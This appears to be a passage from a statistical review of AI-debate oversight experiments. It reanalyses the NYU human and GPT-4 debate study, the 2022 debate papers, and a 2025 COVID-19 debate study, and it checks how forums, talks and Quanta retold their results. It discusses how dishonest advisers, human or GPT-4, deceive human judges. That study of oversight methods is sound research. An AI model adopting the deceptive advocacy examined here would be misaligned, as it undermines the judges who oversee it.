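Whether this result is significant depends on the test. The usual test of two proportions pools the two groups to estimate the standard error, since under the null hypothesis they have the same accuracy. It gives p = 0.043, which matches the published 0.04. Estimating the standard error from each group separately, as in the interval above, gives 0.051. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways of distributing the 49 mistakes between the two groups, gives 0.0499. The pooled test with Yates's continuity correction, a small adjustment for counts being whole numbers, gives 0.063.

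Statisticians disagree about which of these to use. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, claims that most authors recommend always using the correction for two-by-two tables. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, with 500 observations per group, the correction lowered the false positive rate from 5.4% to 4.7% when there was no true difference, but it also lowered power from 81% to 79%. According to *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, Fisher's test has been controversial for 70 years, many of the criticisms also apply to Yates's correction, and people often reduce the dispute to a choice between p-values.

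In this case, the choice of test changes whether the result is labeled significant, but little else. The data favor a benefit, and they are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to one that would raise judges' accuracy from 74% to above the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. Concluding from the corrected test that debate does not help would be a worse mistake than accepting the paper's title. Still, the result is fragile, because if the true benefit were exactly 10.5 points, a repeat of the study at the same size would reach significance only about half the time.

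Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all six would raise the p-value of 0.043 to 0.26. The authors did not correct for multiple tests. They said they had expected a difference between the two human conditions and regarded it as their primary comparison. If so, no correction was needed, but some forum readers were not persuaded.

The evidence for debate is stronger on session length. Human debates took significantly fewer rounds than sessions in any other condition (p < 0.0001). Even if judges were equally accurate without debate, finishing sooner would still be an advantage, and the abstract mentions it right after the accuracy figures.

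### What the robustness checks cover

In an appendix, Michael and colleagues test whether repeated use of the same stories, questions and judges might have distorted the headline result. They first compare the variance of outcomes within stories and within questions with the variance across all sessions. If some stories were much easier to judge than others, outcomes would vary less within a story than overall. For human debate, the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 both within stories and within questions. Only one comparison showed lower variance within a group, and the difference was small. Human consultancies had a variance of 0.20 overall and 0.19 within stories. The researchers conclude that they "don't have clear evidence" of a strong effect of story or question. This is a good way to word a null result from so little data, since there were on average fewer than three human debates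 per story and fewer than two per question.

Even a weak correlation between sessions on the same story could push the published p-value above 0.05. A design effect of 1.07 is enough to do this. Given the average number of sessions per story, a correlation of about 0.05 would produce that design effect, unless sharing stories across conditions offset some of the lost precision.

The second check is a regression that allows for differences between judges. It models the probability that judge $j$ is correct in setting $s$ as

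$$p_{\text{correct}}(s,j) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_{1s} + u_{0j} + u_{1sj})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $\beta_0$ sets the accuracy of a typical judge in human debate, and $\beta_{1s}$ is the change in another setting. The two $u$ terms represent the judge's general skill and any special skill in that setting. The fitted values are 1.8 for $\beta_0$ and −0.7 for human consultancy, which correspond to accuracies of about 86% and 75%. The difference is close to the raw one, and its p-value is 0.0487.

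The authors take this to mean that the result is "still significant" after controlling for judges. The estimate is reassuring, because it shows that a different mix of judges does not explain the gap. The p-value is less reassuring, because models of this kind tend to give p-values that are too small when there are few clusters (here, judges). *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found in simulations that, without a small-sample correction, such models produced false positives 8.4% to 8.6% of the time with six clusters, and slightly more than 5% of the time even with 70. These figures don't carry over exactly, because each simulated cluster received a single treatment, whereas many of the debate judges worked in several conditions. But with at most 19 judges and a p-value of 0.0487, even a slight error of this kind could put the correct value above 0.05.

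The model also has no term for the debaters, the story or the date. Omitting the debaters may matter most, because only two or three people read each story. One unusually good debater could have affected several sessions, and the model would treat those sessions as separate evidence about debate.

### Two descriptions of the AI result

When GPT-4 argued, judges were slightly less accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%). In the introduction, the authors write that "we find no difference" between the two. In the results, they call the accuracies "similar", note that both lie between those for the human conditions, and add that "we do not detect a significant difference with either setting".

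The second wording is better because it reports what a test failed to detect. "We find no difference" is literally false because there was a 2-point difference, though it would probably be acceptable under Murphy and colleagues' looser standard. Neither sentence comes with an interval, and the interval matters far more here than the wording.

The reconstructed counts give a difference of −2.1 points with a standard error of 6.4 and a 95% interval from −14.6 to +10.4 points (p = 0.74). The upper end is almost the same as the 10.5-point benefit observed with people, on which the paper's title is based. The AI comparison therefore cannot rule out a benefit of about that size, or a substantial harm.

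The study had little chance of detecting a benefit of AI debate. The true difference would have had to be about 18 points for the test to have 80% power, but judges already reached 80% accuracy with AI consultancy and could have gained at most about 12 points before reaching the ceiling. Even if AI debate had brought every judge to that ceiling, the test would have come out significant only about 65% of the time.

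The regression in the appendix has a null result that is even easier to misread. It estimates the effect of AI consultancy, compared with human debate, as 0.0 with p = 0.94. The estimate for a typical judge is very imprecise because judges differed from each other much more with AI consultants than in any other condition (the estimated variance is 2.8, against 0.6 or less elsewhere). The result therefore doesn't prove that a single AI adviser is as good as a pair of human debaters.

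### Does debate help more with human debaters?

Human debate significantly outperformed human consultancy, but AI debate did not significantly outperform AI consultancy. Showing that the benefit of debate differs between humans and GPT-4 requires a test of interaction, which tests the difference between the two benefits directly. Comparing significance labels is not enough to conclude that debate works with people and fails with GPT-4.

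*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) shows how to test the difference between two estimates using published summaries. In its example, hormone replacement therapy reduced the risk of fractures by 33% in younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22), but the test of the difference between the two effects gave p = 0.2.

In the debate study, the benefit of debate was +10.5 points with human debaters (standard error 5.3) and −2.1 points with AI debaters (standard error 6.4). The difference is 12.6 points, with a standard error of √(5.3² + 6.4²) ≈ 8.3 points. The ratio of the two is 1.51, so p is about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +28.8 points.

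The data point toward debate helping more with human debaters, but they are also compatible with equal benefits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.6 points, the researchers would have needed about 3.4 times as many sessions, or roughly 1,400 in total. The project had already taken nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two estimates come from different individuals, as Altman and Bland require, but many of the same judges contributed to both. That could make the true standard error larger or smaller than 8.3, depending on how judges' skills carry over between conditions. The second is that percentage points are the right scale. With yes-or-no outcomes, the same data can give different results on different scales. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne,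 2005) shows this with a trial of hip ultrasound in infants, where the test of interaction gave p = 0.14 for risk ratios and p < 0.001 for odds ratios. Such conflicts arise when the groups have very different underlying risks. All four accuracies in the debate study lie between 74% and 84%, so the scale makes little difference, and a test on odds ratios gives p = 0.12.

### The claim about debater skill

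The abstract makes a stronger claim about the AI conditions. In it, the authors "find evidence" that debate performs better and consultancy performs worse when the debaters are more skilled, in this case people. If this is right, debate would become more useful for AI oversight as AI systems became better at arguing, while relying on a single adviser would become more dangerous.

The claim combines two comparisons, both calculated here from the reconstructed counts as before. The other two rows of the table show the benefits of debate already discussed.

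| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate minus AI debate | +6.3 points | −4.1 to +16.7 | 0.24 |
| Human consultancy minus AI consultancy | −6.3 points | −18.8 to +6.2 | 0.32 |
| Human debate minus human consultancy | +10.5 points | −0.03 to +20.9 | 0.05 |
| AI debate minus AI consultancy | −2.1 points | −14.6 to +10.4 | 0.74 |

Both differences go in the direction the researchers expected, but neither is close to significant. They add up to the 12.6-point interaction, so testing them together gives the same p = 0.13. Even a significant interaction would have shown only that debate and consultancy respond differently to more skilled debaters. To show that one rises and the other falls, the researchers would need good evidence for each change separately.

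The paper is inconsistent about these comparisons. The results section reports that the AI conditions do not differ significantly "with either setting", which seems to mean the two human conditions. The abstract bases its claim about skill on comparing those same human conditions with the AI conditions. The discussion is blunter than the abstract, stating with no mention of uncertainty that judge accuracy "increases" when debaters become more capable and that consultancy performs worse.

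The abstract's "find evidence" is milder than "show", and it is correct in the sense used by Greenland and colleagues, who consider any observed difference to be some evidence of an effect. But most readers will assume that a finding in an abstract is statistically significant, especially when the sentences before it report a significant difference. An accurate version of about the same length would say that accuracy was 6 points higher with human debaters than with AI debaters and 6 points lower with human consultants than with AI consultants, but that neither difference was significant.

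The comparison also probably does not isolate debating skill. The human debaters were clearly better. Judges rated them higher for answering their opponents' arguments (2.5 against 1.6 on a five-point scale) and for the quality of their evidence (2.5 against 2.2). GPT-4 used less than half as much quoted material per round, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the students. But GPT-4's developers had also trained it to be helpful and honest, and the authors acknowledge that this may partly explain why it was such a poor liar.

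### Stronger support from dishonest consultants

The best evidence for part of the claim is a comparison that appears in a figure but was not tested. Judges were right in 60% of sessions with a dishonest human consultant and 87% of sessions with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant. If half of the consultants in each condition had to defend the wrong answer, judges would have been right in 29 of 48 sessions with dishonest humans and 33 of 38 with dishonest GPT-4, which agrees with the published totals. The gap would be 26 points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 44 points and p below 0.01. That interval is too narrow because it treats the sessions as independent, and nobody planned the test in advance, but the gap is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

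The pattern reversed with honest consultants. On the same assumption, judges were right about 88% of the time with honest people and 74% with an honest GPT-4 (p = 0.11). A persuasive consultant probably misleads judges more when lying and may help them more when telling the truth. Half the advisers in consultancy are dishonest, so these effects partly cancel out and overall accuracy differs by only 6 points. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the abstract makes, which is that the human consultants were much better than GPT-4 at deceiving judges. An overseer who worries mainly about dishonest advisers may care more about this difference than about average accuracy.

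### The error analysis

To support their claim about skill, the authors also examined every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong, and labeled each mistake with one or more causes. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence in the story. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had been unable to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They argue that better debaters should make the first failure less common and the second more common.

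This is a reasonable argument about mechanisms, and reading transcripts can reveal things that accuracy figures cannot. But the percentages represent 11 of 24 debates and 13 of 25 consultancies, so each has a 95% interval of about 20 points on either side. The four authors who did the analysis had also debated and judged in the experiment. They labeled only the sessions that ended in a wrong answer, so the analysis doesn't show how often honest debaters wasted good evidence and still won. If that happened in nearly half of the successful debates too, wasted evidence would not explain the failures.

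The definitions of the categories also partly determine how the causes compare. The label for withheld evidence refers specifically to a dishonest consultant, so a debate could hardly receive it. The authors never labeled the AI sessions, so the analysis does not compare skilled with unskilled debaters. It supports a prediction about what would happen if skill increased, which later experiments with AI judges, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, test more directly.

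Some of the other labels point away from the prediction. Judges missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the mistaken debates, followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater had encouraged in 29%, and stopped after a single round in 25%. A better honest debater might prevent some of these mistakes, but a better dishonest debater could exploit the same weaknesses. In the body of the paper, the authors write that dishonest debaters would be expected to improve as well and that "further empirical evaluation is still needed". The abstract omits that qualification and says that the error analysis "supports this trend".

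## How forums, journalists and later papers retold these results

*Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* (2023), habryka shared the abstract of the 2023 study on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work. The post's title changes the paper's "unreliable experts" to "human experts", which fits the evidence better because debate had shown a benefit only when the debaters were human. In the comments, readers and two of the study's authors argued over whether the headline result was positive.

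### A verdict before the data

One commenter recorded their reactions to a paper in three stages. Before opening it, they scoffed at the word "promising" in the abstract and guessed that the authors would have used it for any result. They then opened the paper, saw that the authors were academics, blamed the incentives of academic publishing, and concluded that readers were supposed to recognize a "de-facto negative result". Finally, they looked at the data. The error bars seemed too wide for a significant difference, and only one pair among the four conditions was reported as significant, with a p-value of 0.04. The commenter dismissed the headline result without checking whether the authors had corrected for multiple tests.

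The commenter did accept the strongly significant findings that human debates were shorter and that judges rated GPT-4 a much worse debater than people, and was glad that somebody had run the study. But they chose the label "negative" before seeing any numbers, based on a guess about the researchers' motives. The objections they then found in the data support a milder claim, that the evidence for a benefit is weak.

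Another reader replied that the guess about motives was already "falsified", because some of the same authors had published the two 2022 papers whose titles report that debate does not help. Bowman is an author of all three papers, and Vishakh Padmakumar of the two-turn paper and the 2023 one. The reply is a good answer to the charge that the group would present any result as a success, but a weaker one to the charge that this abstract was too favorable, since the lead authors were different and a group can overstate results in both directions.

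### The authors' replies

Julian Michael, the lead author, wrote that he considered the result positive and would have made it clear in the paper if he had not. He then gave several reasons why an experiment like this might miss a real benefit:

- The group's earlier studies had used shorter debates and let judges skim the story, and had found no improvement.
- Each human debate took about two person-hours, so the sample was bound to be small.
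- The benefit of debate should grow with the gap in knowledge between debaters and judges, and a story that takes half an hour to read creates only a small gap.
- Consultancy is a strong baseline when a persistent judge can keep questioning the consultant.

These are good reasons not to read a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect, and they would have been the right defense of debate if the p-value had been 0.4. They do not make a p-value of 0.04 more convincing, and the point about sample size makes it slightly less convincing. A significant result is evidence for an effect to the extent that a real effect would produce one more often than chance would. In a study with 80% power, a real effect is 16 times as likely as chance to produce a significant result (80% against 5%), but with 20% power it is only 4 times as likely.

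The time needed to collect data explains why the researchers stopped where they did. For 80% power to detect a true difference of 10.5 points, they would have needed about twice as many sessions in the two human conditions, or roughly 260 more. Those sessions would have taken about 500 more person-hours, assuming consultancies took as long as debates.

Michael also argued that the result makes most sense as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, which is why judges lost points for each extra round. Michael and colleagues report average scores of −0.89 for human debate and −1.24 for human consultancy. A judge who declared both answers equally likely and stopped at once would score −1, and human debate was the only condition in which the average judge did better. At 0.05 points per round, the difference of 1.3 rounds accounts for 0.065 points, less than a fifth of the 0.35-point gap. The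 rest comes from judges assigning higher probabilities to correct answers. The paper gives no interval for the difference in scores, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on it.

The second author to reply argued that more careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, but not those in consultancies. Together, this author and Michael had judged 36 human debates without an error, and the author guessed that better judging could raise accuracy to 90% or more. A judge with the overall accuracy of 84% would get 36 in a row right only about 0.2% of the time, so the perfect record is unlikely to be luck. But these were the two best of up to 19 judges, picked out after the results were in, and both had helped run the experiment. The reconstructed counts imply that the other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%.

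A fair test of the argument would compare the same two people's accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Michael wrote that they did comparatively worse in the other conditions, though the numbers were small. That is consistent with debate helping skilled judges most, but it is weak evidence for a prediction about judges in general.

### Error bars and multiple tests

The commenter's reading of the error bars was understandable, because the chart looks less favorable to debate than the significance test does. The simple formula, applied to the reconstructed counts, gives 95% intervals for accuracy of about 79% to 90% in human debate and 65% to 83% in human consultancy, which overlap by 4 points. The observed difference was 10.5 points, about enough to reach the edge of significance, but the intervals would stop overlapping only if the difference exceeded 14.5 points. Michael pointed out in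 his reply that the bars were 95% intervals, not standard deviations, so their length already reflected the sample size.

The complaint about multiple tests is harder to settle. Michael's defense is that the comparison between the two human conditions was the "primary endpoint", but this rests on an expectation he described after seeing the results, so readers cannot verify it. However, the timetable supports him. The group developed the consultancy baseline in June 2023 and added AI debaters to its platform in July, so for some weeks the human comparison was the only one available.

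The right correction depends on which claims a reader wants to protect against false positives. If there is only one main comparison, p stays at 0.043. If the benefit of AI debate counts as a second, the Bonferroni correction gives 0.09. Adding the two comparisons of human with AI performance behind the abstract's claim about skill gives 0.17, and including all six pairs gives 0.26. The six-pair version seems too strict, because it corrects for pairs that nobody would have put in a title, such as AI debate against human consultancy. The estimate remains 10.5 points under every correction. A higher adjusted p-value makes the finding less secure, but it is not evidence that debate fails.

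### How much p = 0.04 is worth

A p-value of 0.04 is much weaker evidence against chance than the 24 to 1 odds it seems to imply, and a simple formula gives an upper limit on how strong that evidence can be.

If debate makes no difference and the test's assumptions hold, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If debate has an effect, small p-values become more common. The evidence in a particular p-value is the ratio between how often it would occur with an effect and how often it would occur without one, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. Without an effect, the density of p-values is flat, with a height of 1 everywhere. With an effect, one can represent it by the curve

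$$f(p) = \xi\, p^{\,\xi - 1}, \qquad 0 < \xi \le 1$$

which rises more steeply toward zero as $\xi$ gets smaller. Nobody knows the right value of $\xi$, so the formula uses the one that makes the observed p-value as likely as possible. That value is $\xi = -1/\ln p$, and substituting it gives

$$\text{Bayes factor} \le \frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p}$$

For p = 0.04, the denominator is 2.718 × 0.04 × 3.219 = 0.35, so the limit is about 2.9. Even under the most favorable curve in this family, a p-value of 0.04 is only about 2.9 times as likely as it would be if debate made no difference.

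*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) traces the bound to work by Vovk in 1993 and cites later work by Sellke showing that it is accurate for many common two-sided tests. The bound applies only when p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. *Blending Bayesian and frequentist methods according to the precision of prior information* (2011) sets the limit at 1 for larger p-values. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) discusses another conversion, in which the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is roughly 10 times the p-value. For a p-value of 0.04, that gives 0.4, or 2.5 to 1 in favor of an effect.

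On this evidence alone, someone who gave an effect a 50% chance before the study should therefore be at most 74% confident in it afterward, and someone who gave it a 20% chance should be at most 42% confident. The limit is 8 to 1 for p = 0.01 and about 400 to 1 for p = 0.0001. The difference in session length had a p-value below 0.0001, so the commenter had good reason to accept that finding while doubting the one about accuracy.

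The limit of 2.9 is for an effect in either direction, but the authors had predicted a benefit, and the same data can support a more specific prediction more strongly. If the benefit was equally likely to be anything from zero to 18.5 points, the reconstructed counts favor a benefit over no difference by about 4.5 to 1. The 18.5 points are the gap between the observed accuracy in consultancy and the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. The ratio would reach 7 to 1 only if the prediction had been a gain of exactly 10.5 points. Both ratios assume that the sessions were independent, so the true ratios are probably somewhat lower.

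All of this is weak evidence in favor of debate. The interval runs from just below zero to 21 points, whereas a negative result would have an estimate near or below zero, or an interval that excluded any worthwhile benefit.

The commenter also wrote that they had not expected an effect this small, which is a different complaint from saying there was none. Calling the effect small is also debatable, because the share of wrong judgments fell from 26% in consultancy to 16% in debate, and the gain covers more than half the distance to the ceiling. Anyone hoping for near-perfect oversight may still find the result disappointing.

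### The 2022 results in later accounts

Bowman described the two-turn study in a comment under his own forum post. He wrote that the follow-up results "were negative" but that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, only "not on this task" and not with such limits on time and discussion. "Negative" is too strong for a nonsignificant test on 13 judges, but the comment does restrict the finding to this task and these limits, which the paper's title does not.

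Michael's forum reply in 2023 is probably the best short description of both studies. He mentions the one or two turns, the time limit, and that judges were allowed to skim the story. He also words the result cautiously, writing that the studies "didn't find any improvements".

In 2024, members of the NYU group posted an update on the project that became *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They wrote that the short debates of 2022 "did not help human judges" answer more accurately. Later in the post, they named the dataset and said that judges had only 90 seconds with the story. That was true of the first study, but judges in the second had up to five minutes for each of their two judgments.

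| Account of the 2022 results | Wording | Task | Time limit | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman's comment, 2022 | the results "were negative" | Mentioned | Mentioned | Missing |
| Michael's forum reply, 2023 | "didn't find any improvements" | Mentioned | Mentioned | Missing |
| NYU training update, 2024 | "did not help human judges" | Mentioned | Right for one study only | Missing |
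| Magazine article, 2024 | people "did no better" | Missing | Missing | Wrong |

None of the four accounts gives an interval or any other measure of precision, and the original papers gave none for the effect of the arguments either. All three accounts by the researchers omit the comparison condition, although the result depends on it. Judges with arguments did worse than judges with snippets alone but better than judges with only the story. Perhaps writers omit the condition because it has no convenient name. Accounts of the 2023 study nearly always mention consultancy, which has one.

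### Who wrote the arguments

The article in the table's last row is Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, from November 2024. It describes a 2022 study in which people took a difficult multiple-choice test and large language models (LLMs) provided arguments for different answers. According to the article, people who heard these arguments did no better than "others who didn't interact with LLMs at all".

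The article does not name the study, but the year, format and result fit NYU's single-turn experiment. If that is the study, the description contains a serious mistake, because freelance writers wrote every argument. Bowman had explained in his post that the group expected arguments by skilled people to better show whether the approach could work at all.

The mistake makes the null result easier to dismiss, because a reader in 2024 who believed that language models from 2022 had written the arguments could reasonably assume that newer models would do better. The rest of the article encourages this assumption by describing two 2024 studies in which debate between language models did help, and by quoting Michael's explanation that one of the teams had managed to make its models good enough at debating. But skilled humans wrote the arguments in the NYU experiment, so weak models cannot explain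 its null result. The more likely explanations are the lack of rebuttals, the time limit and the judges' access to the story.

The description of the comparison is also wrong. The null result applies only to the comparison with judges who saw the snippets, not the comparison with judges who had no help. The same people judged in every condition, so there was no separate group of "others".

Quanta Magazine also reports that in a Google DeepMind study debate "always led to more accuracy", across all tasks and setups. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the same team "didn't get positive results" on tasks without a hidden text. Both descriptions have some basis, because the study had more than one baseline. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Compared with a judge who answered alone, the results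 varied from task to task. The Quanta article qualifies "always" two paragraphs later with a warning from Zachary Kenton, who co-led the study, that debate may fail to beat simple baselines on some tasks.

### The 2023 result in talks

Bowman (2023) said in a December talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that debate "significantly outperforms consultancy by about 10 percentage points". He described the reading task and the consultancy baseline in some detail and was open about the limits of the 84% accuracy, which had taken months of intensive work with trained debaters. He did not give the p-value, so a listener could easily have taken "significantly" to mean "by a lot" and would not have guessed that the result was close to the significance threshold.

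In his talk, Bowman said that "it seems like this protocol basically works", and the first takeaway on the slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* is that debate seems to encourage AI systems to help people answer questions they could not have answered otherwise. Neither kind of evidence in the talk tested that claim directly. The NYU results it presented came from debates between people. In early experiments at Anthropic, AI debaters argued before an AI judge, whose accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training. The NYU study also tested AI debaters with human judges, but the slides omit the result. Debate scored 2 points lower than consultancy, with an interval wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Mentioning this would have shown the audience how little evidence there was on the combination that matters most, though it would not have refuted the claim.

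Michael was more careful about scope in his talk. He immediately added that the result came from only one domain and explained that a consultant has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Like Bowman, he called debate "significantly" better without giving a p-value or an interval. He concluded that people should use debate for hard tasks once models become strong enough, but this advice depends on the claim about debater skill, and the 2023 study found no significant differences to support that claim.

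The 2024 training update exaggerates when it states that the error rate in human consultancy was double the rate in debate. The published accuracies imply error rates of 26% and 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. The data are compatible with a true ratio of 2, but the study's estimate was lower.

### Later papers and their reference lists

*Confirmation bias* (2025), whose argument concerns AI advisers that are usually right, says that debate has outperformed consultancy where consultants argue for the correct answer "only 50% of the time". That is the most important qualification for its argument. The researchers add that they know of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method beat open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Their account leaves out the reading task and the uncertainty, but a reader would not mistake it for a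 claim that debate beats ordinary AI advice.

The baseline is easy to misunderstand without an explanation. habryka had shared the 2023 paper partly to ask how dishonest human consultants could deceive judges only 40% of the time, when they could refuse to answer any questions, force the judges to guess, and win half the time. Michael explained that judges could see which answer the consultant had to defend, so a consultant who refused to talk would reveal that the answer was wrong.

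A modern author might also describe the 2022 data differently depending on the baseline. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recommends comparing debate with judges who see only the question and the candidate answers, so that researchers can attribute any improvement to debate. The nearest equivalent in 2022 was the condition in which judges had the story but no help. Against that baseline, the single-turn experiment would have shown a gain of 1 to 5 points, depending on the type of question, and the paper might have had a cautiously positive title. But that comparison would not have shown that the quotations alone did at least as well.

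Reference lists give readers even less information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the two 2022 papers next to each other. The list doesn't show that one experiment had 194 judges and the other's main test had 13, so the two look like equally solid findings that debate does not help. In the reference list of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the title of the single-turn study seems to contradict the paper's own title, and the entry has no room to mention the study's time limit or comparison condition.

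Forum readers sometimes add missing qualifications. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested AI debaters on questions from QuALITY, the dataset the NYU group had used. A commenter who liked the paper objected that its abstract presented debate as consistently helpful without naming the dataset or mentioning that the debaters knew more than otherwise similar judges. The commenter had heard of negative results in other domains, and "perhaps" on other versions of the same task, and suggested treating the paper's result as one case where debate works well. One version of the abstract names the QuALITY task.

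These accounts cannot show how commentators in general treat such results, because there are too few of them and too many come from people who ran the experiments. Among them, forum discussion was not consistently worse than formal writing. The same comment thread contained the harshest misreading of the 2023 study and the most careful description of the 2022 studies.

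## The 2025 COVID-19 study and its nonsignificant subgroup result

The 2023 study observed no benefit from debate when GPT-4 did the arguing, though it was too small to rule one out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) again paired AI debaters with human judges and found a benefit. Judges were right in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies (p < 0.01). But the abstract misreports the result for judges who were skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. It says that debate helps them, although debate's advantage in this subgroup was smaller and nonsignificant.

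### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to favor either answer in advance. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate still works when judges have strong views. They recruited 68 people in the United States with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o argued in all 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

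If all the sessions were independent, the overall benefit of 10.1 points would have a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from about 4 to 16. The true interval is probably wider, since each person judged about 13 sessions on average. If each person used only one protocol and the correlation between a person's judgments was 0.05, the design effect would be about 1.6. The interval would then run from 2 to 18 points, which would still favor debate over consultancy.

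The table breaks the result down by belief. The intervals and p-values are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that sessions were independent and that each belief group supplied half the sessions under each protocol, or 224. The two accuracies for mainstream judges also depend on this assumed equal split.

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
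| All | 60.0% | 70.1% | +10.1 points | +3.9 to +16.3 | 0.001 |
| Mainstream | about 56% | about 71% | +15.2 points | +6.4 to +24.0 | < 0.001 |
| Skeptical | 64.3% | 69.0% | +4.7 points | −4.0 to +13.4 | 0.29 |

### Three reports of one gap

Rahman and colleagues call the 4.7-point gap among skeptical judges nonsignificant (p = 0.2) in the text of their results. That p-value is a little lower than the 0.29 in the table, perhaps because they used a different test or the groups were not quite equal, but both are far above 0.05. The caption of their first figure gives p < 0.01 instead. The gap would have to be more than 11 points to produce such a p-value with about 224 sessions per condition, so the caption must be wrong if it refers to the comparison with consultancy. It may repeat the p-value of the overall result.

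The abstract states that debate "helps skeptical judges who initially misjudge claims move toward accurate views", followed by "+4.7% accuracy" in parentheses, but gives no p-value. This treats a nonsignificant trend as evidence that debate helps. The abstract also omits the interval, which includes both a loss of 4 points and a gain of 13.

The later version did not correct the sentence. In the earlier abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, the human study covered only COVID-19 and debate's advantage was "10% overall". For the abstract at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, the researchers had added climate change claims to the study, restated the advantage as 4–10%, and put "up to" before the figure for mainstream judges. They left the clause about skeptical judges unchanged, including the 4.7.

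The nonsignificant result does not show that debate fails to help skeptical judges. With a subgroup of this size, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true benefit was at least about 12.5 points. If skeptical judges had gained as much as the average judge, about 10 points, the test would still have missed the benefit nearly 40% of the time.

### Two different improvements

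The abstract's sentence mixes two quantities. The 4.7 points are the gap between skeptical judges who saw a debate and those who heard a consultant. But "move toward accurate views" describes a change in the same judgments over time, which the study also measured. Skeptical judges were right 62.0% of the time before debates and 69.0% afterward, a gain of 7 points.

The 7-point gain supports the sentence better, and it could even be statistically significant. If there were 224 debates, the number of correct judgments rose from about 139 to about 155. A paired test uses only the judgments that changed, comparing how many became right with how many became wrong. If 27 became right and 11 became wrong, the net gain would be 16 and p would be just under 0.01. If 48 became right and 32 became wrong, the net gain would be the same but p would be about 0.07. So the caption's p < 0.01 is possible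 for the gain after debate, but impossible for the gap with consultancy.

Even a significant gain would not show that the debate format caused it. Skeptical judges might also have improved after hearing a single adviser or thinking about the claim for a few more minutes, which is why the study included a consultancy condition. If judges began at about 62% there too, consultancy brought them to 64.3%, and only the remaining 4.7 points of the gain after debate would be due to having two advisers instead of one. The data therefore give some support to the claim that skeptical judges were more accurate after debates than before, but much less to the claim that debate helped them more than consultancy did.

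Both figures cover all skeptical judges, including those who were right from the start, but the abstract's sentence is about skeptical judges "who initially misjudge claims". Judgments that begin wrong have an accuracy of zero, so any change of mind is an improvement, even one made at random. A fair test would compare debate and consultancy on how many wrong judgments each corrected, weighed against how many right judgments each made wrong.

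### Did mainstream judges gain more?

The abstract describes the improvement as "most significant" for mainstream judges. Whether "significant" means large or statistically significant, the sentence implies that debate helped one group more than the other. As in the 2023 study, that claim requires a test of the difference between the two groups' benefits.

The two benefits differ by 10.4 points before rounding. The standard errors are about 4.5 points each, so the standard error of the difference is

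$$\sqrt{4.5^2 + 4.4^2} \approx 6.3$$

and the 95% interval runs from −2 to +23 points, with p about 0.10. This is weak evidence that mainstream judges benefited more. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the researchers would have needed nearly three times as many sessions, about 2,600 in all.

The overall result is also evidence about skeptical judges, since the two groups may not differ. If debate helps both groups equally, the best estimate for skeptics is the overall 10 points, with an interval that excludes zero. If the groups have nothing in common, the best estimate is 4.7 points. The true effect is probably between these, so debate more likely than not helps skeptical judges. The abstract's claim may well be correct, but the case for it depends on using the mainstream judges' results to estimate the effect on skeptics.

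Most of the difference between the groups comes from consultancy. Mainstream judges were only about 2 points more accurate than skeptics after debates, but about 8 points less accurate after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may particularly benefit people with mainstream views by exposing them to competing evidence and counterarguments. Their transcript analysis gives little support to this explanation, because AI raters detected debaters using conflicting evidence equally often with both kinds of judge, on 67% of claims. It may be more useful to ask why mainstream judges did so badly with a single adviser, if that was more than chance.

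### What the mixed-effects models add

Rahman and colleagues did run a test of the interaction, which Michael and colleagues had not reported for their own contrast between human and AI debaters. They used a mixed-effects logistic regression, the same kind of model as in the appendix of the 2023 study. For participant $i$ and claim $j$, it is

$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_i + \beta_2 D_i + \beta_3 B_i D_i + \beta_4 L_i + u_i$$

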